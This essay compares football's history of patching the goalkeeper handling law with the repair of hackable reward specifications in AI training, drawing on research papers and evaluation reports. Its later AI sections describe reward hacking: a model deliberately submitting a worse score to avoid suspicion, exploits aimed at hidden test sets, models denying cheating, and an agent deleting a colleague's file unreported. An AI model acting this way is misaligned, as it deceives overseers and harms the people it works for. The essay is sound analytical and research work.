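| 2021 | The same | Wording, sanction | Added | None by 2026 |
| 2025 | Holding the ball too long | Wording, detection, sanction | Added | None by 2026 |
| 2026 | Tactical timeouts | Sanction | Trial protocol | Trial under way |

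Eleven of the seventeen needed another patch, six of them within four years.

Tabarelli's full list of changes on Nachspielzeiten helps with two uncertain dates. It puts the increase from two steps to four in 1931, which agrees with the FA's chart. It also gives 1938 as the year goalkeepers were allowed to restart the count by bouncing the ball, which means the loophole was open for 29 years. The 1931 entry adds that goalkeepers could carry the ball again, but this is wrong, because Law 8 in the FA's chart for that season still forbade it.

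### Counting the words

The next table shows the number of words on goalkeeper handling in six editions of the Laws. The count includes the goalkeeper's offences, the definitions they depend on, IFAB's printed decisions about those offences, and the clause on tricks. It excludes headings, introductory lines, penalties shared with other offences, and advice to referees. The latest text comes from The Football Association's *Law 12 Fouls and Misconduct* (2025).

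| Edition | Source | Holding the ball | Second touch | Passes and throw-ins | Tricks | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–32 | The Football Association | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 37 |
| 1991–92 | IFAB | 202 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 258 |
| 1994–95 | IFAB | 201 | 62 | 18 | 139 | 0 | 420 |
| July 1999 | IFAB | 105 | 22 | 36 | 153 | 0 | 316 |
| 2001–02 | IFAB | 79 | 22 | 36 | 153 | 0 | 290 |
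| 2025–26 | The Football Association | 124 | 16 | 45 | 106 | 97 | 388 |

The 2025–26 Law contains the trick clause twice, once under free kicks and once under cautions. Counting it once reduces the total to 335 words. The total also includes a 17-word sentence protecting the goalkeeper from challenges, because that sentence is part of the passage on holding the ball. Earlier editions covered charging the goalkeeper in a separate clause, which the count excludes.

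IFAB rewrote the Laws as a whole in 1997 and 2016, so some of the differences between editions are only editorial. Word counts are also a crude measure of complexity, because a long clause can be easier to apply than a short one. Cauble (2019) writes that politicians who complain about complicated law often rely on "superficial proxies", such as the number of tax brackets. The 2025 passage on holding the ball is much longer than the 2001 one, but part of the added text is an instruction for the referee to count on his fingers, which makes the rule easier to follow.

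### Have the patches become rarer?

The best evidence for convergence is that some loopholes have stayed closed. Goalkeepers have not been allowed to handle the ball outside their penalty area since 1912. They have not been allowed to pick up a team-mate's deliberate kick or throw-in since the 1990s, apart from the 2019 exception.

The remaining exploitation also seems less harmful than it was. In 1967 New Zealand's *Press* described goalkeepers jogging around with the ball for up to half a minute. In 2025 IFAB still complained of holds longer than 20 seconds, but in the following season even the slowest goalkeeper in the Premier League averaged less than eight seconds. The first two figures describe bad cases and the third is an average, so the improvement is smaller than it looks, but it is probably real because nobody has reported 20-second holds becoming routine again.

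But patches have not become rarer. Four of those in the table date from 2020 or later, and only one from the 22 years from 1998 to 2019. A long gap between patches can mean either that a rule works or that nobody is enforcing it. For most of those 22 years, goalkeepers ignored the six-second limit and referees let them.

Published chronologies can also make patches look rarer than they were. The section of Tabarelli's list on goalkeepers' handling has nine changes by the FA or IFAB up to 1901, six from 1902 to 1949, and three from 1950 to 1999. But that section omits the changes of 1982, 1983, 1985 and 1991 and the 1997 rule on throw-ins, and the list puts the back-pass changes of 1992 and 1993 under another heading. Adding these seven brings the total for the last period to ten, so the counts no longer show a steady decline.

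### What IFAB added and what it removed

The case for a ratchet is that thirteen of the seventeen patches added text to the Law book. The total grew more than tenfold between 1931 and 2025. In 1994–95 the ban on picking up a team-mate's kick took 18 words, and the clause against getting around it took 139.

However, IFAB has also removed a lot of text. Between the 1994–95 and July 1999 editions, it added about 75 words on throw-ins, tricks at free kicks and a time limit, yet the total fell by 104 words. It dropped the decision against goalkeepers who lay on the ball. It also dropped the 1985 distinction between defenders inside and outside the penalty area, so a touch by any other player now allowed the goalkeeper to handle the ball again. The ban on kicked back-passes and the trick clause had together made that distinction almost unnecessary.

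A better measure let IFAB make further cuts. The July 1999 edition put a limit of "5-6 seconds" in the decisions printed beside Law 12, slightly before IFAB added six seconds to the Law itself. By 2001–02 IFAB had removed both that decision and the general offence of wasting time. It later cut the trick clause from 153 words to 53, although the shorter version also covers goal kicks.

Removing text from a rule can reopen a loophole. The 1991 decision treated a deliberate parry as possession, but the 2025–26 definition of control does not mention parrying. It covers trapping the ball between the hands or against a surface, holding it on an open hand, and bouncing or throwing it.

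Read literally, the law again allows a goalkeeper to pat down a weak shot, pick the ball up later and still have the full eight seconds to use. Nobody seems to have complained about goalkeepers doing this, so the deletion may have been harmless, or goalkeepers may yet exploit it and add another entry to the table.

The count also misses text outside Law 12. IFAB's *Law changes 25/26* (2025) lists new cross-references in the Laws on goal kicks and corner kicks. The Football Association's *Law 12 Fouls and Misconduct* (2026) has the same goalkeeper clauses as the year before and a shorter list of ways to delay a restart, but it refers readers to other Laws and their protocols. IFAB's *Laws of the Game 2026/27* (2026) includes separate protocols on substitutions, treatment off the field, and countdowns at throw-ins and goal kicks. A count limited to Law 12 would therefore suggest that the rules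 on delay became simpler in 2026, even though their total text grew.

The football record therefore ratchets, but not strictly. IFAB adds text whenever it closes a loophole, and removes text mainly when it rewrites the Laws of the Game as a whole or finds a measure that makes older clauses unnecessary.

### Finding another way to the goalkeeper's hands

Most of the patches between 1967 and 2021 dealt with how the ball got back into the goalkeeper's hands. Each time IFAB closed one route, players could turn to another, from bouncing the ball to short exchanges with a defender and eventually to kneeling passes. On this view, IFAB never reduced the incentive to waste time, and each patch only led players to the next method.

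The best reply is that the later methods were harder or riskier to use. A goalkeeper could bounce the ball by himself, but to exchange passes he needed a team-mate nearby and no forward close enough to intercept. A kneeling pass was awkward and, once FIFA had acted, could earn a yellow card. If players lose part of the benefit each time they change methods, displacement and convergence can happen together.

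The effect of repeated patches depends heavily on how much players lose each time they switch methods. If five patches in a row each push players to a method that gains half as much as the one before, the last method gains only about 3% of what the original did. If each new method gains 90% as much, the last still gains 59%. Nobody has measured these losses in football. The low number of kneeling passes suggests a steep drop after 1993, but players lost almost nothing when they switched from using a defender inside the area to using one a yard outside it.

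Some displacement was also welcome. After 1992, many goalkeepers learned to pass with their feet instead of finding another way to use their hands, which suited lawmakers who wanted more attacking football. The evidence is weak for the most recent suspected displacement, from holding the ball to feigning injury.

### Why some patches held

Football has done well at limiting where the goalkeeper may handle the ball and which passes he may pick up, but worse at limiting delay. IFAB patched the rule on goalkeepers' steps four times between 1967 and 1985, and in 1997, 2000 and 2025 it changed how referees dealt with goalkeepers who held the ball too long.

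The 1912 patch has lasted 114 years, while the 1967 patch lasted 15. How much a player lost by switching to the nearest legal alternative explains this difference better than whether the rule had a visible test, since anyone could see the halfway line and count steps. After 1912, a goalkeeper who wanted to bounce the ball to halfway had to stop at the edge of his area, which defeated most of the purpose. After 1967, a goalkeeper who wanted to restart his step count only had to put the ball down for a moment.

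The wording of the six-second limit survived for 25 years, but referees hardly ever enforced it, so goalkeepers didn't need a way around it. A patch therefore also needs a penalty that officials are willing to use.

This explanation comes from a few cases with known outcomes, so it needs testing on new ones. It predicts that the eight-second limit will last if referees keep counting honestly. The trial rule on injured goalkeepers looks less likely to last, because it exempts head injuries and a goalkeeper can fake one almost as easily as a hip injury. If IFAB adopts that rule and the exemption causes no trouble for ten years, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.

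### When to write a rule and when to leave a standard

Legal scholars have studied the same choice between a test fixed in advance and one that an official applies afterwards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses it in terms of cost. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers must work out its content beforehand. A standard costs more to use, because people have to guess what it requires and officials have to decide what it means. Other things being equal, a rule is worth writing if

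cost of writing the rule < number of cases × cost saved per case.

Team-mates kick the ball to goalkeepers in practically every match, so it was worth deciding in advance that the goalkeeper may not pick it up. Kneeling passes are rare, and a list of every strange way to move a ball without kicking it would take a long time to write and seldom be useful. By this reasoning, IFAB was right to write a specific rule for kicked passes and cover tricks such as the kneeling pass with a general standard.

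Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from how detailed a law should be. The 1985 step clause and the six-second limit were both rules, but the step clause was far more complicated, so IFAB could simplify the Law and still keep a fixed limit.

The argument from frequency has a problem, because conduct may be rare only until a rule makes it advantageous. Hardly anyone knelt to pass a football before July 1992. David Weisbach raised this problem for taxation in "Formalism in the Tax Law" (1999). Taxpayers search for unusual transactions that the rules happen to favor, so lawmakers who rely on rules alone have to keep writing new ones for transactions that few people would otherwise make. Weisbach argued that an anti-abuse standard can spare lawmakers this work and keep the ordinary rules simple, because it lets officials override results obtained by defeating the rules'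 purpose.

The trick clause fits his argument well. In 1994–95 the ban applied to a ball "deliberately kicked to him by a team-mate", and the 2025–26 wording only replaces "him" with "the goalkeeper". IFAB never had to add knees, shins or kneeling headers to the ban, whereas it had to keep lengthening the step clause.

However, the step clause is also a counterexample, because an anti-abuse standard did not keep it simple. From 1967 it too had such a standard beside it, the clause against tactics used merely to hold up the game, but IFAB still needed to rewrite the step clause in 1982, 1983 and 1985.

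The difference is probably how hard it was for referees to judge motive. To apply the time-wasting clause, a referee had to find a bad motive in ordinary behavior, such as a goalkeeper walking about with the ball. When a defender kneels beside the ball with nobody near him, his motive is fairly obvious. Weisbach's argument seems to work only if referees are willing to apply the standard.

Like anti-abuse rules in tax law, the trick clause can extend the ban but not relax it. A referee can punish a contrived header as an attempt to evade the ban on kicks, but can't excuse a defender under pressure who kicks the ball back with no thought of wasting time. This stops players from using the rule's purpose as a second loophole, but some harmless passes remain offences.

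### The cost in predictability

The usual objection to standards is that people can't tell beforehand what they allow. For example, between 1992 and 2007, American instructors reversed their advice to referees on chipping the ball up for a team-mate to head back to the goalkeeper. A defender who learned the Law under one version of the advice could have misjudged whether the same pass was legal under the other.

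Tax law has had similar trouble. In *The substantive canons of tax law*, Choi writes that United States courts applying anti-abuse doctrines have traditionally weighed the facts of a case while ignoring the tax statute involved. Some judges consider the statute anyway, so the doctrines are applied inconsistently. Choi would treat them as presumptions that the statute's text or purpose can rebut. The trick clause avoids part of this problem because it protects one short ban with a well-known purpose. Referees can still disagree about whether a chip and a header were contrived, but they know which rule the players may have been trying to evade.

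The uncertainty also mostly affects players who plan something unusual. A defender who heads a cross away towards his goalkeeper is unlikely to be penalised. The 1994–95 decision made this explicit by opening with a statement that a player could pass to his goalkeeper with his head, chest or knee. The 2025–26 clause omits that assurance, which makes it shorter but slightly less helpful to an honest player.

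Anti-abuse standards need repair too. Loutinsky (2021), in *Gladwellian Taxation*, argues that general anti-avoidance rules depend on how judges interpret them and that governments must often rewrite them. The Canadian rule went through several versions. *What's in a name* calls the American rule against abusive partnership arrangements a failure and examines the part that tax practitioners, the tax authority and the Treasury each played in that failure.

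IFAB also had to extend the trick clause to free kicks and goal kicks, but it did so over 28 years, mostly because players found new restarts to use. By contrast, it rewrote the step clause three times in four years to deal with small changes in how goalkeepers moved. The trick clause's standard didn't end the patching, but it seems to have slowed it and led to some inconsistent decisions.

### Unnoticed loopholes and changing aims

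The table can include only loopholes that lawmakers noticed and decided to close. The exemption that let injured goalkeepers stay on the pitch was in the guidelines by 2010, but it appears in the table only in 2026, when IFAB approved a trial. Goalkeepers may have been exploiting it for most of that time. Other tricks may have been too local or too subtle for IFAB to hear about. Exploitation could therefore have been common even in periods with few entries in the table.

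Some of the patches since 2020 may reflect better measurement rather than worse behaviour. Analysts and observers now time delays, whereas lawmakers in 1967 had to rely largely on complaints. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to apply the same test to old and new matches, for example by timing how long goalkeepers held the ball in a sample of recordings from each decade.

The lawmakers' aims also changed. The words about protecting the goal were gone from the Laws by 1903, and the limit on carrying was first meant to curb running and later to curb delay. IFAB reversed its 1981 view that back-passes did not waste time. FIFA's president, João Havelange, praised this flexibility in the preface to the 1991 edition, writing that the Laws "follow the march of time".

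A loophole is conduct that the wording allows but the lawmakers don't want, so whether conduct counts as a loophole depends on what they want at the time. By IFAB's view in 1981, the back-pass was not one. The 1992 ban was therefore partly a new policy, and the seven years that the table gives for the 1985 wording reflect a change of mind as well as a failed patch. Judged by the aims of 1992, however, goalkeepers had been exploiting the back-pass for as long as the Laws had allowed it.

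The record can't show 150 years of steady progress towards the rule's purpose, because that purpose changed. It is better evidence over shorter periods when the aim stayed the same, such as the campaign against time-wasting since 1992. IFAB closed the back-pass loophole quickly in that campaign, but took until 2025 to find a time limit that referees would enforce.

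## When repairing a reward can be shown to stop

Football's lawmakers changed their aims as they patched the rules, and they never had a full list of what players might try. Patching provably ends if the aim and the list of possible behaviours both stay fixed.

Suppose an engineer trains a cleaning robot with a reward specification, a rule that scores its behaviour. The engineer wants a clean house, but the rule uses a proxy, awarding points for the dust the robot collects. The robot can learn one of five policies, or patterns of behaviour, and training always finds the one with the highest proxy score. Whenever that policy is bad, the engineer lowers its proxy score to its true score. The numbers are invented.

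| Policy | True score | Proxy at the start | After one patch | After two patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the whole house | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Clean one room | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tip out the bin and vacuum up the dust again | −1 | 12 | −1 | −1 |
| Vacuum the soil out of the plant pots | −3 | 10 | 10 | −3 |

Only the first policy satisfies the engineer, so the other four are bad. Training finds the bin trick first and the plant pots second. Both are examples of reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. After two patches, training finds the policy that cleans the whole house, so the reward needs no more repairs.

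Repair must end because each patch removes one policy from the set of bad policies that score at least as well on the proxy as the best good policy. It adds none, because no other score changes. Repair therefore takes at most as many rounds as there are bad policies. This example has four, but two rounds were enough because only two were in the set at the start. The other two, cleaning one room and doing nothing, never outscored cleaning the house.

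### When the count never reaches zero

The argument fails if the robot can always invent another trick. Suppose it has endless variations on tipping out the bin, and the nth variation scores 8 + 4/n on the proxy. The scores run 12, 10, 9.33, 9 and so on, always above the 8 points for honest cleaning. After 100 patches the best remaining trick leads by about 0.04 points, but training still selects it over honest cleaning.

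*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) repeatedly attacked and rewrote the rubrics that score a language model's answers. Most of the repairs gave credit for a specific correct statement instead of a vague mention of the topic. The exploit's average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01, but the honest answer scored higher on only 33% of the tasks, up from 0.1%. Whether that counts as success depends on how strongly training responds to small differences in score. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), loopholes were still accumulating after 100 rounds of written patches.

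The argument also fails if a patch lowers the score of good behaviour. Suppose the engineer patches the bin trick by deducting four points each time the robot empties its bin. The cheating robot empties it three times, so its score drops from 12 to 0. But the robot that cleans the whole house has to empty its bin once, so its score drops from 8 to 4, and cleaning only one room now scores higher, at 5. The patch removed one bad policy from the count and added another. If this keeps happening, repair may never end, and an old exploit can return once the honest score has fallen below it.

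This is a common fault in automatic repairs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked at programming tasks in which a model earns its reward by passing tests. When language models wrote extra tests to block wrong solutions, the reference solution failed 61.9% of them. The auditors caught these faulty tests by running every new test on the reference solution first. For 290 of 324 confirmed wrong solutions in one dataset, they ended with a test that the reference solution passed and the wrong one failed. The check protects only good behaviour that somebody has an example of, so a different correct solution could still fail.

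### Why limiting the policies matters

The engineer needed only the top-scoring policy to be good. A stricter requirement is that the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when this is possible. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

first reward of A > first reward of B, and second reward of A < second reward of B.

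They proved that over all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one gives every policy the same score.

Their example of a cleaning robot helps show why. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, it has eight policies, and the proxy never reverses the owner's ranking of any two, because an extra point on the proxy always makes up for a dirty kitchen.

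If the robot can act at random, the two rewards can rank policies in opposite orders. One policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, so it averages 0.5 points on both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, so it averages 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the owner's reward.

The general proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two rewards use weights that point in different directions, a small change in those frequencies can raise one reward and lower the other. Such a change is possible whenever the policies form a continuous range in every direction. Restricting the robot to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because each of those sets still contains such a range.

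The result does not apply to a finite list of policies, because such a list has gaps. If the weights of a reward change gradually until they are the exact opposite of what they were, any two policies must tie before they swap places. At the first tie, the new reward differs from the old one but has not reversed any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a detail of this part of the theory. The policies, when plotted by how often they take each action, must not all lie on a single line, or every pair would tie at the same moment.

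The impossibility result is less alarming than it sounds because it relies on a strict definition of hackability. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to find it. Skalse and colleagues concede that this definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan call the definition "clearly too restrictive". For a proxy reasonably well correlated with the true reward, they ask only whether optimising it produces a policy worse than some reference policy. A repaired reward is much more likely to pass this test than the stricter one.

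### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the engineer's job. Their algorithm, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts with a proxy that a person has written and a reference policy, which can be as crude as an imitation of a few demonstrations. It then repeats four steps:

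1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run that policy and the reference policy k times each, and get a judgement on which run is better for all k² pairs.
3. Fit a correction to all the judgements collected so far. The correction is a neural network that adds or subtracts reward at each step of a run.
4. Add the correction to the original proxy and start again.

The comparisons locate the error because the trained policy does whatever the current reward overvalues. If the proxy gives its runs more points but the judge prefers the reference runs, the proxy must be wrong about something that differs between them. The algorithm models the chance that the judge prefers run 1 to run 2 as

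1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total corrected rewards of the two runs. It then looks for the correction that best explains the judgements.

A correction can fix a wrong ranking by raising the reward of the preferred run or lowering that of the rejected one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most reward hacking comes from proxies that give too much reward to something, so they favour lowering. One penalty keeps the correction close to zero on pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly. Another keeps it close to zero on the preferred run when the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, so most of the change falls on the exploit, as in the toy example. Both penalties weaken as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, in case the proxy has errors of another kind.

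The simplest test environment is a grid in which a robot should water all the tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing on a sprinkler square, from which the tomatoes only look watered. A rival method compared only the trained policy's runs. It learned that passing three tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler was better than passing fewer, and never explored the rest of the grid. Another method learned a reward from scratch. After 1,800 comparisons, it rewarded every visit to a tomato, so the robot stayed at one plant.

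The reference policy solved the first problem by giving the algorithm examples of runs that did not go to the sprinkler. But the policy watered only three tomatoes, and without the two penalties the algorithm overvalued those three and stopped exploring. With the penalties, the algorithm lowered the reward for the sprinkler and left the other tomatoes worth watering.

### Results in four environments

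The other three environments are simulations of more practical problems, and in all four the original proxy leads to reward hacking.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Result of training on it | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Lower costs at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
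| Controlling self-driving cars near a motorway | Rewards average speed | Cars block the slip road so that nobody can join | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Pays for visiting the sprinkler | The robot stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their algorithm with five others. Two learned a reward from scratch, two learned a correction by other means, and one kept the proxy but limited how far the trained policy could move from the reference policy. After two updates, the new algorithm did much better than all five on every task except traffic, where it matched one of the methods that learned from scratch. Its policies also outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks.

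The first results came from only three runs of each method, so the researchers added six more for the four rivals that learn from comparisons. On every task except traffic, their algorithm beat each rival by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. This test is lenient because the algorithm had several rounds in which to succeed. The stronger finding is that no rival significantly beat it on any task once the comparisons had begun.

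The algorithm needs a proxy reward that contains some information. It still worked when the reference policy acted at random, but it did not get close to the best result when it started with a random reward in the tomato grid.

A computer, rather than a person, generated these comparisons from the true reward, with some random errors. At a minute each, 6,241 comparisons would take a person 104 hours per round. People may also make more mistakes than the computer did. In the tomato grid, the algorithm tolerated slightly noisier judgements but did worse with twice the noise, which would lower the chance of judging a pair correctly from, for example, 90% to 75%.

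### What the theorem guarantees

The paper's Theorem 4.3 concerns the moment when another round of repair leaves the trained policy unchanged. At that point,

true reward of the trained policy ≥ true reward of the reference policy.

The theorem takes for granted that training finds the best policy for the current reward. It also assumes that:

- the two penalties fade away over time;
- the judge makes no mistakes, and goes by how far the choices in each run fall short of the best possible ones;
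- the algorithm always compares the trained policy with the reference policy;
- each policy has a finite number of possible runs, and the judge compares every pair;
- all runs start from the same situation, which any problem can be rewritten to satisfy;
- the repaired reward agrees with every judgement so far.

If the policy has not changed, the judge has already compared all its runs with all the reference runs, and the repaired reward agrees with those judgements. The policy is the best one for the repaired reward, so none of its runs scores lower than any reference run under that reward. The judge must therefore have rated none of them worse either. Since the judge is always right, the policy is at least as good as the reference on average.

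The experiments do not meet these conditions. The simulated judge made errors, relied on total reward and saw only a sample of runs. The good results are therefore evidence for the algorithm but do not confirm the theorem.

The theorem does not specify how soon the policy will stop changing, but its proof implies a rough limit. The algorithm keeps all its old comparisons, so a policy that is worse than the reference can't come back once the judge has compared the two. If training always produces a policy that doesn't act at random, each worse policy can appear only once, which is the same bound as in the toy example. But the number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of situations. With three possible actions in each, six situations allow 729 policies and thirty allow about 200 trillion.

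The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the result is close to what the designer wanted. Suppose the cleaning robot's reference policy is to do nothing, and the repaired proxy happens to rank cleaning one room first. The judge also prefers one clean room to none, so there is nothing left to correct, and repair stops at a true score of 4 out of a possible 10. The paper includes a small example of the same problem.

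A better reference policy makes the guarantee stronger. According to the proof, every run of the final policy is at least as good as every run of the reference. If the reference policy ever produces a perfect run, even by luck, every run of the final policy must be perfect too. A policy that acts at random would sometimes produce one, but the judge would then have to compare all its possible runs. The tomato grid has about 10^60 possible sequences of moves, since there are four possible moves at each of 100 steps.

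Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also conclude that the repaired reward is unhackable in the 2022 sense, but only for a set of two policies, the trained one and the reference. This adds little, because it means only that the two rewards do not rank those policies in opposite orders.

A different theorem in the paper does address how close the algorithm gets to the best policy. It covers a version that explores other policies when the usual comparison would teach it too little. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, this version's total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks, but halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The researchers did not use this version in the four main environments because the extra exploration was impractical.

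The insulin task shows why it matters that training finds the best policy for the repaired reward. When the researchers trained a new policy on that reward for much longer than they had during the repair, the policy's true performance eventually got worse. The shorter training had probably not been long enough to expose the remaining errors in the reward. On the traffic and pandemic tasks, longer training gave the same or better results.

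### Removing the exploited part of a reward

A designer may have a model but not the reward used to train it. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover the reward from how training changed a language model's answers, and then remove the part the model exploited.

They give a second network one answer from the trained model and four from the model before training, and teach it to pick out the trained model's answer. They use the score it learns to assign each answer as an estimate of the reward. In tests with five known rewards, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones. Models trained on the estimates won 48% of comparisons with the original trained models, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

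The method then splits the estimated reward into many features, such as a preference for long answers or for stock refusal phrases. It flags any feature that adds to the reward on known examples of hacking and whose average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. Finally, it retrains the model without the flagged features, or with a penalty for them.

| Method | Proxy reward minus true reward | Refusals of harmless requests | Refusals of harmful requests |
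|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Best earlier method tested | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Flagged features removed | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Flagged features penalised | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

The last column matters because a model also needs refusal phrases to turn down harmful requests. A crude patch could have made the model too compliant, much as the deduction punished the honest robot for emptying its bin. The repaired models did not become too compliant, and their general abilities stayed within 3% of the original's.

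Beigi and colleagues need about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking to decide which features to flag, so someone has to recognise an exploit before the method can remove it. They tested only one round of repair. Further training on the cleaned reward might lead to exploits that were not among the examples, and there is no proof that repeated repairs would ever end.

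## What football can and cannot teach about patching rewards

Footballers look for loopholes between their other duties. A goalkeeper gets a few chances per match to try something new, and a failed experiment can lead to a goal for the other team. An AI system in training makes attempt after attempt, and the only penalty for failure is a low score.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on eleven mathematicians who spent three months using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score. A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs. One user found that a program had defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. If the score depends on the length of a list, such a program can report any length. A goalkeeper who wastes time can't do the equivalent,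 which would be to change what counts as a second.

Patches can still converge when the search for exploits is fast. If the bad policies form a fixed list, as in the cleaning-robot example, a faster search only reaches the end sooner. The range of the search matters more, because a system that can alter what is being measured has many more bad policies to find. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, language models trained in four environments with built-in flaws often learned to exploit those flaws without being told to. In this respect, patches are less likely to converge for rewards than for the Laws.

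### Who hears about an exploit

Roose bounced the ball to halfway in front of crowds, so everyone in football knew about it. Exploits in AI are much less public. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, 16 of them newly documented, from the work of over 100 researchers. They write that such stories circulate mostly as cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes.

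A developer can still fix the flaws it finds in its own logs, but other developers may leave the same flaws open for years, so secrecy slows convergence across the field. But publication carries a risk that football doesn't have, because language models learn from text and could learn exploits from a published catalogue. The security company Gray Swan publishes a record of how AI models behave on safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

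### Testing and enforcing a patch

Engineers' clearest advantage over IFAB is in testing. IFAB had to try out the eight-second limit in live matches, and it can't replay an old season with new wording. An engineer can rerun a known exploit against the patched score within minutes and also check that honest work still scores well.

AlphaEvolve's users had a test stage that took little compute and a second AI system that scanned each new experiment for known kinds of reward hacking. These caught many common exploits before a long run. New exploits still appeared often, and one mathematician said that when an experiment seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". So the users launched a short run, checked it for exploits, changed the specification and started again. They began runs of several days only once the short ones looked sound.

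Repairing a reward can create a new problem. In one exchange, a mathematician wanted the smallest set of hyperplanes, or flat slices, that would cut every edge of a higher-dimensional shape. Progress stalled because the score gave no credit for getting close. The obvious repair was to reward cutting most of the edges, but the mathematician pointed out that the 99% case is "very different" from the 100% case. The team settled on partial credit with a heavy penalty for each missed edge. This gave the search a direction, but it also gave credit to sets that didn't solve the problem.

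The eleven users created over 2,300 experiments and published several papers from the results. Patching evidently converges well enough to be useful when an expert who can recognise a worthless answer works on one problem at a time. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many exploits each user had to block, so we can't tell how quickly it converges.

Rules written into a reward are also easier to enforce than football's, provided the scoring program can detect breaches. Referees were reluctant to enforce the six-second limit, whereas a scoring program applies its penalty whenever it detects a breach.

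Suppose honest work earns 6 points, undetected cheating 10 and detected cheating −10. A policy that always cheats averages 10 − 20p points, where p is the chance of detection, so honesty pays better once p is above 20%. Now suppose that the checks cover 40% of tasks and the system can tell which ones. It can work honestly on those and cheat on the rest, for an average of

0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.4 points.

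Raising the penalty to −1,000 makes no difference, because the system never incurs it. The designer has to check more tasks, or make the checks harder to predict. Goalkeepers could exploit predictable enforcement in the same way when referees warned them before penalising them.

### Reading the exploiter's purpose

A referee has to infer purpose from a defender's actions, but engineers can sometimes read a model's purpose because many models write out their reasoning before they act. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) quotes models discussing how to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores their work.

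However, the written reasoning is incomplete. Højmark and colleagues ran two checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 on tests designed to reveal this behaviour. The models mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%, so they sometimes took such an action without mentioning the grader. Anthropic also monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes that the model was aware of being graded, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

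This is still more evidence of motive than any referee gets, and it makes convergence somewhat more likely as long as models keep writing down their reasons. Asking models about their motives afterwards is less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

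### Cheating in developers' own models

Developers' reports contain stranger cases than anything in the football record. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal details of a hidden test set.

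Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's internal patterns differed between environments where cheating was easier and those where it was harder, and that the difference grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the pattern associated with the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so part of its score had depended on tracking the grader.

These reports are good evidence that developers are looking for exploits and finding them. They provide less evidence about whether the repairs last, because none of the findings above comes with a history like that of the goalkeeper's Law, which dates each patch and the next exploit of the same kind.

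Gray Swan's tests from December 2026 come closer to measuring how much cheating remains. The company gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which the agent cheated. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios covered 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

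| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

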